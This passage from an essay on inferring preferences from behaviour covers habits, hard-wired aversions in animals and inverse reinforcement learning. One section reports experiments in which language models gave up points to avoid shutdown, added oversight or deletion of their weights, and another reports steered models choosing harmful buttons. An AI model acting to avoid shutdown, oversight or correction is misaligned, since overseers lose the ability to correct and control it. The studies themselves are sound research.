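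The change in the odds is more informative than the odds themselves. In the example, B's share rises from 8% to 19%, so an observer who also has the model from before the reward training can tell that the training favored B. Experiments on language models often leave out this earlier model. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives exp(−1), from which an observer who knows β can calculate the reward gap. An observer who doesn't know β can still compare the sizes of different gaps.

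The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers don't always use an explicit penalty. They still consider the formula a reasonable approximation, because training starts from the original policy and rarely runs until the policy stops changing, so the model usually stays fairly close to where it began.

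Some training methods amplify a model's initial tendencies. In the method Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The copy favors responses similar to that answer, which is more likely to be of a kind the model already gives often. In a simple test with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded groups, the model ended up choosing only from the group it had slightly favored at the start, however strong the penalty. With ordinary reinforcement learning and a penalty, it kept choosing from both groups. A model that always gives the same one of two equally good answers may therefore have started with only a slight tendency toward it.

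### Why reward is not proof of what a model values

Even an observer who recovers the rewards exactly learns only what the training favored, which may not be what the model values. In the derivation, r is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the probabilities of responses, and the model need not represent or pursue it. Similarly, the overtrained rats learned to press the lever because it gave them food, but by the time of the test they no longer pressed it to get food.

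Models can also learn different things from the same rewards. Suppose the trainers always reward choosing B, and B always happens to be listed second. A model that has learned to choose B and a model that has learned to choose the second option will make the same choices and earn the same rewards. Swapping the order would show which rule a model has learned, but an experimenter has to think of that difference before testing for it.

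One could also try a version of the devaluation test on a model by training it to choose B because B brings some benefit, telling it that B no longer does, and then letting it choose without further training. If it switched to A, that would be some evidence that its choice had depended on the benefit. If it kept choosing B, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have understood or believed what it was told. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had the same problem with people, since those who misunderstood the instructions were more likely to seem to choose out of habit.

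## Is a hard-wired aversion a preference?

Unlike habits, some responses are built in from the start. Suppose four people are served oysters at a hundred dinners and never eat one. Ann hates the taste but would eat one for $100. Ben got food poisoning from an oyster years ago, and would probably go back to eating them if he tried a few that didn't make him sick. Carla keeps kosher. She wouldn't break the rule for $100, and she wouldn't want to be rid of it. Dan gags as soon as an oyster touches his tongue, even when he has decided to swallow it.

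Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan all chose zero oysters in a hundred dinners, but for different reasons. Ann strongly dislikes them, Ben has learned to avoid them, and Carla follows a rule she endorses. Dan has a hard-wired aversion, a built-in avoidance that doesn't depend on what the agent expects to gain or lose. These categories can overlap, since a taste aversion starts with one bad meal but may then work much like Dan's gagging.

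*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* compares built-in responses to a program whose designer chose the best action for each situation in advance. No designer can foresee every situation, so the program needs general rules, which sometimes trigger the wrong action. Experimenters can create a situation where the built-in response is wrong and see whether the animal adjusts.

### Responses that defeat their own purpose

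Some of the clearest experiments of this kind test approach rather than avoidance. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks one at a time in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup. For half of them, a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If the chick walked 10 cm toward the cup, the cup retreated 20 cm and the gap grew by 10 cm. To eat, the chick had to walk away from the food and let it catch up. For the other half, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so walking toward it worked but took longer.

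The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each. Those that could reach the cup by approaching it succeeded on 94% of trials if everything they could see moved with the cup, and on 99% if only the cup moved. Those that had to walk away to reach it succeeded on 22% and 35% of trials, respectively. When Hershberger then switched the motor off, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials. An observer who recorded only how each step changed the distance to the cup might conclude that the unsuccessful chicks disliked food.

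Slowness to discover the trick only partly explains the chicks' failure. When only the cup moved, the chicks first learned to go to the right spot, which Hershberger had marked with shiny tape, and eat there. Then they got worse, because they began turning toward the cup too early and chased it away. One chick in the harder version did well by keeping its eyes off the food. It sidestepped with its head up until it was level with a piece of tape above the cup, then lowered its head and ate, and it failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the others. Another chick became afraid of the cup after being hit by it several times, but running away also backfired, because it brought the cup closer.

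In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) treat the chicks as one case of a conflict between built-in responses and what an animal has learned about its actions. Their main example is a pigeon that sees a key light up just before food arrives. Pigeons peck the lit key even though the food comes whether or not they peck. If the experimenter cancels the food whenever the pigeon pecks, the pigeon pecks less but doesn't stop, so it loses food.

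Their model adds the urge to peck to a softmax rule. Let the food be worth 1, so that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. Let ω, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the built-in response, and let v be the amount of food the pigeon has come to expect per trial. Once the pigeon has learned what each action brings, the model gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{hold back})}{P(\text{peck})} = \frac{1}{T}\left[(1-\omega) - \omega v\right].$$

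The first term in the brackets is the learned advantage of holding back, and the second is the built-in pull toward the key, which grows with the food the pigeon expects. With T at 0.2 and ω at 0.8, the pigeon ends up holding back on about 38% of trials. An observer who knows the temperature but leaves out the built-in response will infer that pecking is worth 0.10 more than holding back, when it is worth 1 less.

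Offering more food doesn't help this pigeon. If we double the food, both terms in the brackets double for any given rate of holding back, and the pigeon ends up holding back on only about 34% of trials, because the larger meal also strengthens the urge to peck. (If ω is below two thirds, more food does help.)

Dayan and colleagues found fewer experiments of this kind on avoidance, partly because a threatened animal may flee, freeze or fight, so there is no single response to penalise. They cite a report that squirrel monkeys bit a restraining leash more when experimenters punished them for biting it. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* cites evidence that repeated electric shocks can make an animal freeze more often, although punishment should make a response less common.

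In this account, the built-in system serves the same goal as the rest of the animal, getting food, but through a much smaller set of actions, mostly approaching and withdrawing. The pigeon's pecks are therefore poor evidence that it values pecking. But according to *Animal emotion*, researchers often can't tell which system produced a response, and both may have contributed.

### An aversion that reversed overnight

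The chicks and pigeons kept responding the same way when it no longer made sense, but built-in reactions can also change very quickly. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with a metal lever that popped out of the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

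After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the lever without the salt water. The rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it the first time it came out. They hadn't tasted the salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it. Their reaction to a second lever, which had always predicted sugar, didn't change, and they still ignored a third that predicted nothing. Some days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

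The rats' long training record would have led an observer to predict, wrongly, that they would avoid the lever on the very next trial, because the record covered only one bodily state. The rats had learned that the lever signaled salt, and how attractive that made it depended on a built-in reaction that varies with the body's need for sodium. A hard-wired response can therefore depend on circumstances, and a perfect record of avoidance doesn't show that the agent would avoid the thing under all conditions.

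It isn't clear how far this result generalizes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt is the only food its authors know of that can be either a punishment or a reward, depending on the body's state. Rats can also fail to make a similar adjustment when their needs change. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes how Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they favored the lever only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty.

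The post suggests that built-in circuits respond mainly to what is about to happen. The salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. This fits another finding from the same research, that rats trained while hungry kept pressing for food when full but often didn't open the flap to get it.

### Zero choices in a hundred

An option that the agent never picks causes a statistical problem even if the circumstances never change. If the agent picks A a hundred times and never picks B, the odds on B are zero, and the softmax rule turns zero odds into a utility of minus infinity.

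A hundred trials don't justify that estimate. If the agent picks B with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no B in a hundred trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the data support an upper limit of roughly 3% on the frequency of B. At temperature 1, this means A is better by at least 3.5. There is no upper limit on the gap, because a larger gap always fits the data better. With 10,000 trials and no B, the minimum gap rises to 8.1, but we still couldn't tell a very large dislike from an infinite one.

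An analyst who needs a finite number has to assume something beyond the record, often by adding imaginary choices to it. Adding one choice of each option makes the odds 101 to 1, for a gap of 4.6. Adding half a choice of each gives a gap of 5.3, and adding a hundredth gives 9.2. The agent's actual choices are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the analyst's prior, which is what the analyst assumed before seeing those choices.

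The 3% limit also assumes that the trials are independent, and Ben's aren't, because one bad oyster caused all his refusals.

A program that blocks an action produces the same record. Suppose a delivery robot never uses Mill Street because its software deletes every route along it before the robot compares the rest. After a hundred deliveries, the 3% limit on frequency still holds, but the minimum utility gap of 3.5 doesn't, because the robot might have ranked a Mill Street route first if the software hadn't deleted it.

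### Raising the price

A trade-off test can help distinguish a strong dislike from a block. An experimenter gradually makes it harder to avoid something and sees whether the agent ever stops avoiding it. For example, we could close other roads so that avoiding Mill Street adds one minute to the robot's trip, then ten, then an hour. If the robot accepts the ten-minute detour but takes Mill Street when the detour is an hour, it isn't blocked, and the longest detour it would accept is somewhere between the two. If it never takes Mill Street, it may be blocked, or the detours may have been too short.

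The test would separate Ann from Dan, but Carla wouldn't give way either. To distinguish her from Dan, we could serve them both a mushroom that looks and feels like an oyster, and tell them what it is. Carla can eat it because her rule is about oysters, but Dan may still gag.

An experimenter can also offer an option that carries a small risk of the avoided outcome. Someone who thinks the outcome is terrible should give up something to avoid even a 1% risk of it, but an agent that merely can't perform an action has no reason to. What the agent gives up shouldn't strengthen the response being tested, the way the extra food did for the pigeon.

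Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, ran a version of this test on eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told each model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number earning that many points. But choosing 3 brought a penalty of severity 0 to 10. The penalties were less computing power, restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight, or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. They asked each question 50 times at each of the 11 levels, for a total of 550 choices per model and version.

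In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and version, choices depended significantly on severity. In 15 of these, the model switched from mostly choosing 3 to mostly avoiding it somewhere within the range. Only 5 combinations met the researchers' additional requirement that the change be large and orderly. Another 17 showed a weaker effect, and 26 showed no trade-off.

The deletion results are the most informative because severity there meant the probability of deletion, from 10% at level 1 to 100% at level 10. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points when the probability was zero and avoided them at every higher level. The zero-risk prompt also mentioned deletion, so the word alone can't have triggered the avoidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted risks of up to 40% and refused risks of 50% or more.

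If we treat these choices as trades, we can calculate how many points each model's weights were worth to it. Avoiding the risk means giving up one point, so a model that values its weights at L points should accept a risk p whenever pL is less than 1. Opus 4.1 therefore valued its weights at 10 points or more, with no upper limit, while Sonnet 4.5 valued its weights at between 2 and 2.5 points. It's hard to believe that a model that cared about its survival would value it at less than the prize for one round of the game. Sonnet 4.5 may not have taken the threat seriously, or it may have followed a simple rule such as "avoid it if the chance is at least half".

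Mikaelson and colleagues varied the severity of the penalty, but avoiding it always meant giving up one point, so their results don't show whether Opus 4.1 would accept a 10% risk for a thousand points. We would need to know that to call its aversion absolute. The zero-count problem also affects their statistics. When a model always takes the 3 on one side of a threshold and never on the other, a steeper curve always fits better, so the data can't determine the slope, which they report as −4.61 for Opus 4.1.

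Their standard for a coherent preference is also debatable. They count gradual change as the strongest evidence, but under the softmax rule, gradual change is a sign of noise. An agent with an exact threshold and no noise would switch all at once. A model that never reacts to a penalty may also be coherent, since the prompt told it to maximise points. The lack of a trade-off in 26 combinations therefore doesn't show that those models had no preferences.

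The researchers also told models that this was the final round, to check whether they avoided penalties only to protect their future scores. Opus 4.1 still avoided deletion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5's reaction to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had been protecting future points. But its slope only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and this test had a fifth as many samples, which is enough to explain the loss of significance.

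Other experimenters change a model's internal state instead of describing a threat. *The Pain Axis* (2026) took a pattern of internal activity associated with pain, added it to Qwen 2.5 models while they ran, and tested whether they would press buttons for relief, even when doing so caused harm. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) re-examined this work and found that a sadness pattern made one model choose harmful buttons as often as the pain pattern did, about 56% of the time, when the alternative was a switch connected to nothing. When the alternative was turning on a desk lamp, the pain pattern led to harmful choices 13 to 68 percentage points more often than the sadness pattern. The two patterns do differ in effect, but in the lamp trials the model wasn't told that the harmful button would bring relief. It is therefore hard to interpret these choices as accepting harm to stop the pain.

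### Trained refusals

Language models also refuse some requests because of their training, and these refusals may be hard-wired aversions. *The Pain Axis* reports a related case in which the models almost always answered that, as AIs, they didn't experience pain, and wouldn't engage with the task. The researchers had to train this answer away with 1,684 examples before they could run the test. Until then, the models would have given the same stock answer whatever they would otherwise have chosen.

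Suppose a model is given a dangerous request a hundred times and refuses every time. Reward training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can produce this without blocking anything. If refusing and complying start out equally likely, the reward for refusing is higher by 10, and the penalty's weight β is 1, the odds of refusing after training are about 22,000 to 1. A separate filter that intercepts the request before it reaches the model would produce the same record, but we could learn nothing about the model from it.

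One sign of a hard-wired refusal is that it extends to harmless requests. If a model also refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, it is probably reacting to the word "kill" rather than to any expected harm. Making refusal more harmful is a less informative test. An experimenter can tell the model that people will die unless it complies, but a model that still refuses may not believe the story, or may follow a rule of ignoring such stories, which would be sensible because anyone can make one up. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training makes the Claude models express preferences only in the most critical situations, and suggest testing versions of models from before that training.

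### Preference or constraint?

The main argument for counting hard-wired aversions as preferences is that they are stable dispositions. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, it shouldn't matter that Dan's comes from a reflex, especially as it predicts very well what he will leave on his plate. The objection is that a locked door also produces stable behaviour, and the fact that a prisoner stays in his cell every night doesn't mean he prefers it. A defender of the dispositional view can reply that the prisoner has no choice, because he can't leave. That seems right, but then we have to ask whether Dan can swallow an oyster, and we can't tell from his record.

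A preference can be about an act itself, so an aversion that ignores consequences can still be a preference. The argument against this is that a preference should respond to what the agent stands to gain or lose, but Carla ignores the $100 and most people would still say that she prefers not to eat oysters. A ranking that puts one act below everything else at any price is consistent, even though no finite utility can represent it. Carla's behaviour still depends on what she believes she is eating, as the mushroom showed, and Dan's may not. Whether behaviour depends on the agent's beliefs seems a better test than whether a large enough reward would change it. By this test, the chicks' chasing wasn't a preference for being far from food, and Opus 4.1's avoidance of deletion is at least a candidate for a preference, since it depended on the stated risk.

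*Preference vs Aversion* argues that the two are separate kinds of motivation that can conflict. It retells a story about the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon for the first time and later became mildly ill after drinking red wine. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall, but the sight of the slices put him off, and when he managed a bite he couldn't stand it. The trip is hard to explain if he had a single ranking, but if wanting melon and being averse to it are different states, the walk is evidence of the first and the refusal is evidence of the second.

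An observer who only wants to predict what Dan will eat can treat his aversion as a very low utility. Someone choosing on Dan's behalf would do better to treat it as a constraint. A planner that gave oysters a utility of −1,000 would keep him away from any restaurant with a small chance of serving them, even though he might happily go and order something else.

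## Can inverse reinforcement learning separate values from decision-making?

To choose well for Dan, an observer has to know which of his refusals come from his values and which come from how his body turns those values into action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes the decision-making process is known and estimates only the values.

In the standard setup, an agent moves between states by taking actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R gives a number for each step. The agent tries to maximise the discounted total

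$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots,$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. The observer knows everything except R, sees the policy, and looks for an R that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out this problem for optimal agents and described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal.

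### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Those reward functions always include a useless one that gives every step the same reward. All policies then earn the same total, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Martin calls this a degenerate solution in lecture slides on IRL. An observer who assumes the softmax rule can exclude it, because a softmax agent with a constant reward would choose at random.

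Other wrong answers are harder to exclude. Suppose a cat is either in the kitchen or in the garden, and each minute it stays or moves. Its discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions it might have:

| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Goes from kitchen to garden | 1 | −8 |
| Stays in the garden | 1 | 2 |
| Goes from garden to kitchen | 0 | 10 |

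The best policy under both rewards is to go to the garden and stay there, even though the cat likes being in the garden under Reward 1 and seems to hate going out and love coming in under Reward 2. With Reward 2, the cat gets a reward of -8 for going out, then 2 a minute forever. Those later rewards are worth 20 once the cat is outside and 18 from the kitchen, so going out is worth 10. Waiting a minute first is worth 9. Reward 1 gives the same two totals. In the garden, staying beats leaving by 10 to 9 under Reward 1 and by 20 to 19 under Reward 2. The difference between the two options is always 1, so a softmax cat would also behave identically under both rewards.

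Reward 2 comes from Reward 1 by potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

$$R_2 = R_1 + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the potential is 0 in the kitchen and −10 in the garden. Along any path, each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state is left, which the cat can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the best policy. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

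Chance outcomes add another ambiguity. Suppose a woman buys lottery tickets that win 1% of the time. She might value winning at 100 and losing at 0, or she might enjoy buying a ticket and value that at 1, whether or not it wins. Either way, a ticket is worth 1 to her on average, so she makes the same choices.

### What the standard models can recover

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the three most common behavioural models. The optimality model assumes the agent takes only the best actions. The softmax model applies the softmax rule to each action's long-run value, which is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. The maximum-entropy model assumes the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable and accounts for it when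 planning.

Under the softmax and maximum-entropy models, two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by shaping and the kind of reshuffling in the lottery example. Neither change affects how policies rank. So if the model is right, an observer with unlimited data can learn which of any two policies is better for the agent. The remaining ambiguity makes no difference to anyone choosing for the agent in the same environment.

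An optimal agent reveals less, because the observer can learn which policies are best but almost never how the others rank. A cat that always goes to the garden might find the kitchen slightly dull or unbearable. Even to learn the full set of best policies, the observer has to see the agent take every action that is tied for best.

These guarantees don't extend to a new environment. If the lottery raises the chance of winning to 50%, a ticket is worth 50 to a woman who values winning, but still only 1 to a woman who enjoys buying tickets. Skalse and Abate prove that under all three models, any change in the transition probabilities, however small, can make the estimated reward as wrong as possible. For example, suppose a woman values winning at 1,000,000 and losing at −10,100. A ticket is again worth about 1 to her when the chance of winning is 1%, but about −1,009 when it falls to 0.9%.

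Watching the agent in several environments can reduce this ambiguity, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An observer who saw the woman buy tickets at both 1% and 50% would soon know whether she cared about winning.

### Opposite values behind the same behaviour

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into the two parts. The argument that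 this can't be done from behaviour alone has five premises:

1. The observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation.
2. Every reward function fits that policy if we combine it with a suitable planner.
3. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd, and these are about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and hardly changes how simple the pair is.
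5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones.

If all five hold, neither the person's behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations will lead the observer to the reasonable pair.

The first premise favors the observer by ruling out a lack of data as the problem. Watching the person in more environments therefore won't help, although it did with the lottery.

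A man who always gives up his seat to older passengers illustrates the second and fourth premises. He may be rational and value giving it up. He may value keeping it but be anti-rational, so he always does what he values least. Or he may value nothing and have a planner that ignores the reward function and always makes him stand up. Such a planner fits any reward function.

The third premise needs a measure of simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong use the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program can generate the policy from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into an absurd pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.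 The reversed pair only needs two minus signs. The programs for these absurd pairs are therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.

The fifth premise is a conjecture with qualitative support. A reasonable pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to contain that difference and many others like it. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine which choices are mistakes, so the reasonable pair has to contain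 extra information.

If the argument is right, then whatever policy an AI chooses to help a person, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst one it could have chosen.

### Is the argument too strong?

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. In Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. Watching her for longer would seem to settle it, since we could see how she responds when Bob flirts and what she tells her closest friends.

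Armstrong replies that these observations settle the matter only because we already assume a lot about how people behave. An agent could want love yet act exactly as a money-lover would in every situation, including in what it tells its friends, but it wouldn't be human in the way we understand humans. People agree on what someone wants because they share these assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong call them normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely, and we can't learn them from observation alone.

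Armstrong concludes from this that the problem is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because researchers could find out which assumptions people use to infer each other's preferences and build those into a machine. A commenter objects that this is no easier than the original problem, because a person's way of inferring preferences is as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agrees that it's no easier but denies that it's insoluble. The commenter also points out that people can be wrong about each other's preferences, so a machine that copied their judgements would copy their mistakes.

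Another objection is that we could measure simplicity differently. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in an odd enough language the reasonable pair would have the shortest code. Mindermann and Armstrong admit this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negation are short. They also consider measures that count computing time, but these don't obviously help, because an absurd pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy inside it.

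A critic could also dispute the fifth premise. Human behaviour comes from a brain, and the shortest program for that behaviour might run something like a planner on something like a reward function. The absurd pairs would then contain the reasonable pair, so they would be slightly longer. Nobody has shown this to be false, but it would be a lucky coincidence if the shortest program divided into a planner and a reward function exactly where people separate values from mistakes.

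Even then, the fourth premise would remain. Small differences in length could matter, but which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, and the minus signs add ten bits, the reversed pair is about a thousand times less likely. But in a language whose basic search command finds the smallest number, which would suit an engineer who minimizes losses, the reversed pair would be shorter. So simplicity seems a poor reason for believing that the man on the bus wants to give up his seat. A much better reason is that people rarely do the opposite of what they want, and that is a normative assumption.

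### Looking inside the agent

The impossibility result applies to observers who see only what the agent does. Two programs can behave identically but work differently, and Armstrong argues that we may then reasonably attribute different preferences to them. For example, someone who reads the software of the delivery robot that never uses Mill Street can see whether it deletes routes that use the street or compares them with others and ranks them low.

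Access to an agent's internals can rule out many of the absurd pairs of planner and reward. If a chess program scores thousands of positions and moves toward the highest score, it clearly isn't a planner that ignores its reward. A program that looks up each move in a stored table might make the same moves without scoring anything.

For people, Armstrong proposes looking for the models they form of situations and the labels "better" and "worse" they attach to what happens in them. This still assumes that the labels are the person's preferences, and the commenter gives a good example of how that assumption could fail. If I imagine what you want, my brain contains a model of you with its own labels, and those aren't my preferences. An observer also has to decide whether a reflex such as Dan's gagging expresses a value. Armstrong thinks the reflex doesn't, but the person's attitude toward it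 does. By that standard, Dan's decision to swallow the oyster is better evidence of his values than his failure to do it.

Machines are easier to inspect than brains because an experimenter can read and change every number in them. But the numbers in a trained network are unlabeled, so researchers have to find out which internal quantities work as scores, for example by changing one and seeing whether the choices change accordingly. They would then know what drives the choices, but would still have to assume that this is what the machine values. That assumption seems harmless for a chess program, but much less so for an agent with habits and built-in responses, because those drive choices too.

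### When the behavioural model is wrong

In practice, IRL researchers choose a behavioural model and hope it's close enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors in the model are harmless. It considers an observer with unlimited data who fits one model to an agent that follows another.

The answer depends on what the observer needs to know:

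| Model the observer assumes | Errors that still let it find the best policy | Errors that still let it rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Softmax | any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | only a wrong temperature |
| Maximum entropy | some, but with no simple description | only a wrong weight on the bonus for unpredictability |

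The softmax result for finding the best policy is encouraging because it holds even when the real noise doesn't resemble softmax noise, as long as the agent chooses the best action more often than any other. The agent that gave up on a good option after one unlucky trial doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the pigeon that pecks the lit key and loses its food.

Assuming softmax can also mislead an observer about an agent that likes to keep its options open. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome worth 1, and another leads to a room with ten outcomes worth 0 each. A softmax agent at temperature 1 takes the first door 73% of the time. A maximum-entropy agent gets a bonus for choosing unpredictably. If that bonus has a weight of 1 and the agent doesn't discount, it values the second door at the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, and takes it 79% of the time. An observer who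 assumes softmax would conclude that the outcomes behind the second door are better.

All three models require the correct discount factor. Suppose the cat has Reward 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, so it goes to the garden and stays there, but the observer thinks its discount factor is 0.7. At 0.7, a cat with Reward 2 would stay in the kitchen. Going out gives a reward of -8, and the best it could do afterwards is come straight back in for a reward of 10, which is discounted to 7. The observer would therefore reject the cat's true reward function because it doesn't predict the cat's behavior.

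A difference of 0.01 between the assumed and real discount factors is enough if the potential of the garden is −1,000 instead of −10. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure errors on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how much an agent could lose by following one reward function instead of the other. They can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one. The same is true if the observer has the transition probabilities slightly wrong. This is a serious problem because researchers often pick a discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and it's hard to tell afterwards which one an agent used.

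However, these worst cases need huge rewards that almost cancel out, as when a woman values a lottery win at a million and a losing ticket at minus ten thousand. An observer who can exclude such rewards may do much better. In the extreme case where only one kind of step has any reward, Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor needn't do any harm, because it doesn't affect which policy is best. They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the estimated reward, but, as noted in the 2024 paper, the proof relies on agents that care about almost nothing. The theorems show that a nearly correct model isn't enough by itself, but not how often IRL goes badly wrong with ordinary people and ordinary rewards.

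### Adding false beliefs and temptation

One response is to build known human failings into the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) starts with a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats departures from rationality as random noise will predict the smoking well and infer that the person prefers to smoke.

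Evans and colleagues instead assume that people discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Unlike the constant discount factor above, this makes people change their minds as an outcome gets closer. With k at 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Thirty days later, the same person prefers the $100, because $110 a day away is worth only $55.

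Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 2 units of pleasure at once and 6 units of harm five days later. With this discounting, smoking now is worth 2 − 6/6 = 1, so the smoker has a cigarette. A cigarette two days from now is worth 2/3 − 6/8, or about −0.08, so the smoker plans to stop by then. But when that day comes, smoking immediately is again worth 1. The smoker can therefore smoke every day for years while always intending to quit the day after tomorrow, even though every cigarette does more harm than good.

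Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that discount like this. A naive agent, like this smoker, doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. A sophisticated agent foresees this and tries to avoid temptation. In their main example, an agent walks through a small town to find lunch. The naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

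The model also allows for false beliefs. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as a noodle shop being open, and updates these probabilities when it sees something relevant. The observer starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, and levels of impatience and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the agent's path.

Allowing for time-inconsistency can reverse the conclusion that a simple count would suggest. In one test, an agent ate donuts twice and went to the vegetarian café once, by the longer route. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. Without time-inconsistency, the same method favored the donuts and treated the café trip as noise. The detour is evidence for the café because someone who simply preferred donuts would have no reason to avoid the donut shop.

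Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated path, after two earlier episodes in which the agent seemed to prefer the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, 71 people saw one of the paths without that background and wrote their own explanations. They proposed false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One person suggested that the agent had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The model's three leading explanations matched the judges'. It ranked temptation lower because temptation explains the path only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. If the café is much better than the donuts, the agent won't give in, and if it's only a little better, the agent won't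 set out for it.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut lunches and the one café lunch, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The reported margin was 7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. But if people had taken the most frequent choice as the preferred one, nearly all should have said donuts.

These experiments show that the model's inferences about preferences resemble people's. They can't show that the model finds the agent's true preferences, because they use human judgement as the standard, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority. The model also makes a normative assumption by putting the impatience into the planner and treating the undiscounted utilities as what the agent really wants. Someone else could put the impatience into the reward function and say that the smoker cares more about today.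 Both versions predict the same smoking. The smoker's regret is a reason to prefer the first version, as is any attempt to avoid temptation, such as leaving the cigarettes at a friend's house. But preferring it for these reasons requires us to decide that regret and self-restraint count for more than the smoking does.

### Learning from difficult decisions

Uncertainty can help an observer infer an agent's preferences. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study inverse decision theory, in which an observer infers how an agent weighs two kinds of mistake from a series of yes-or-no decisions.

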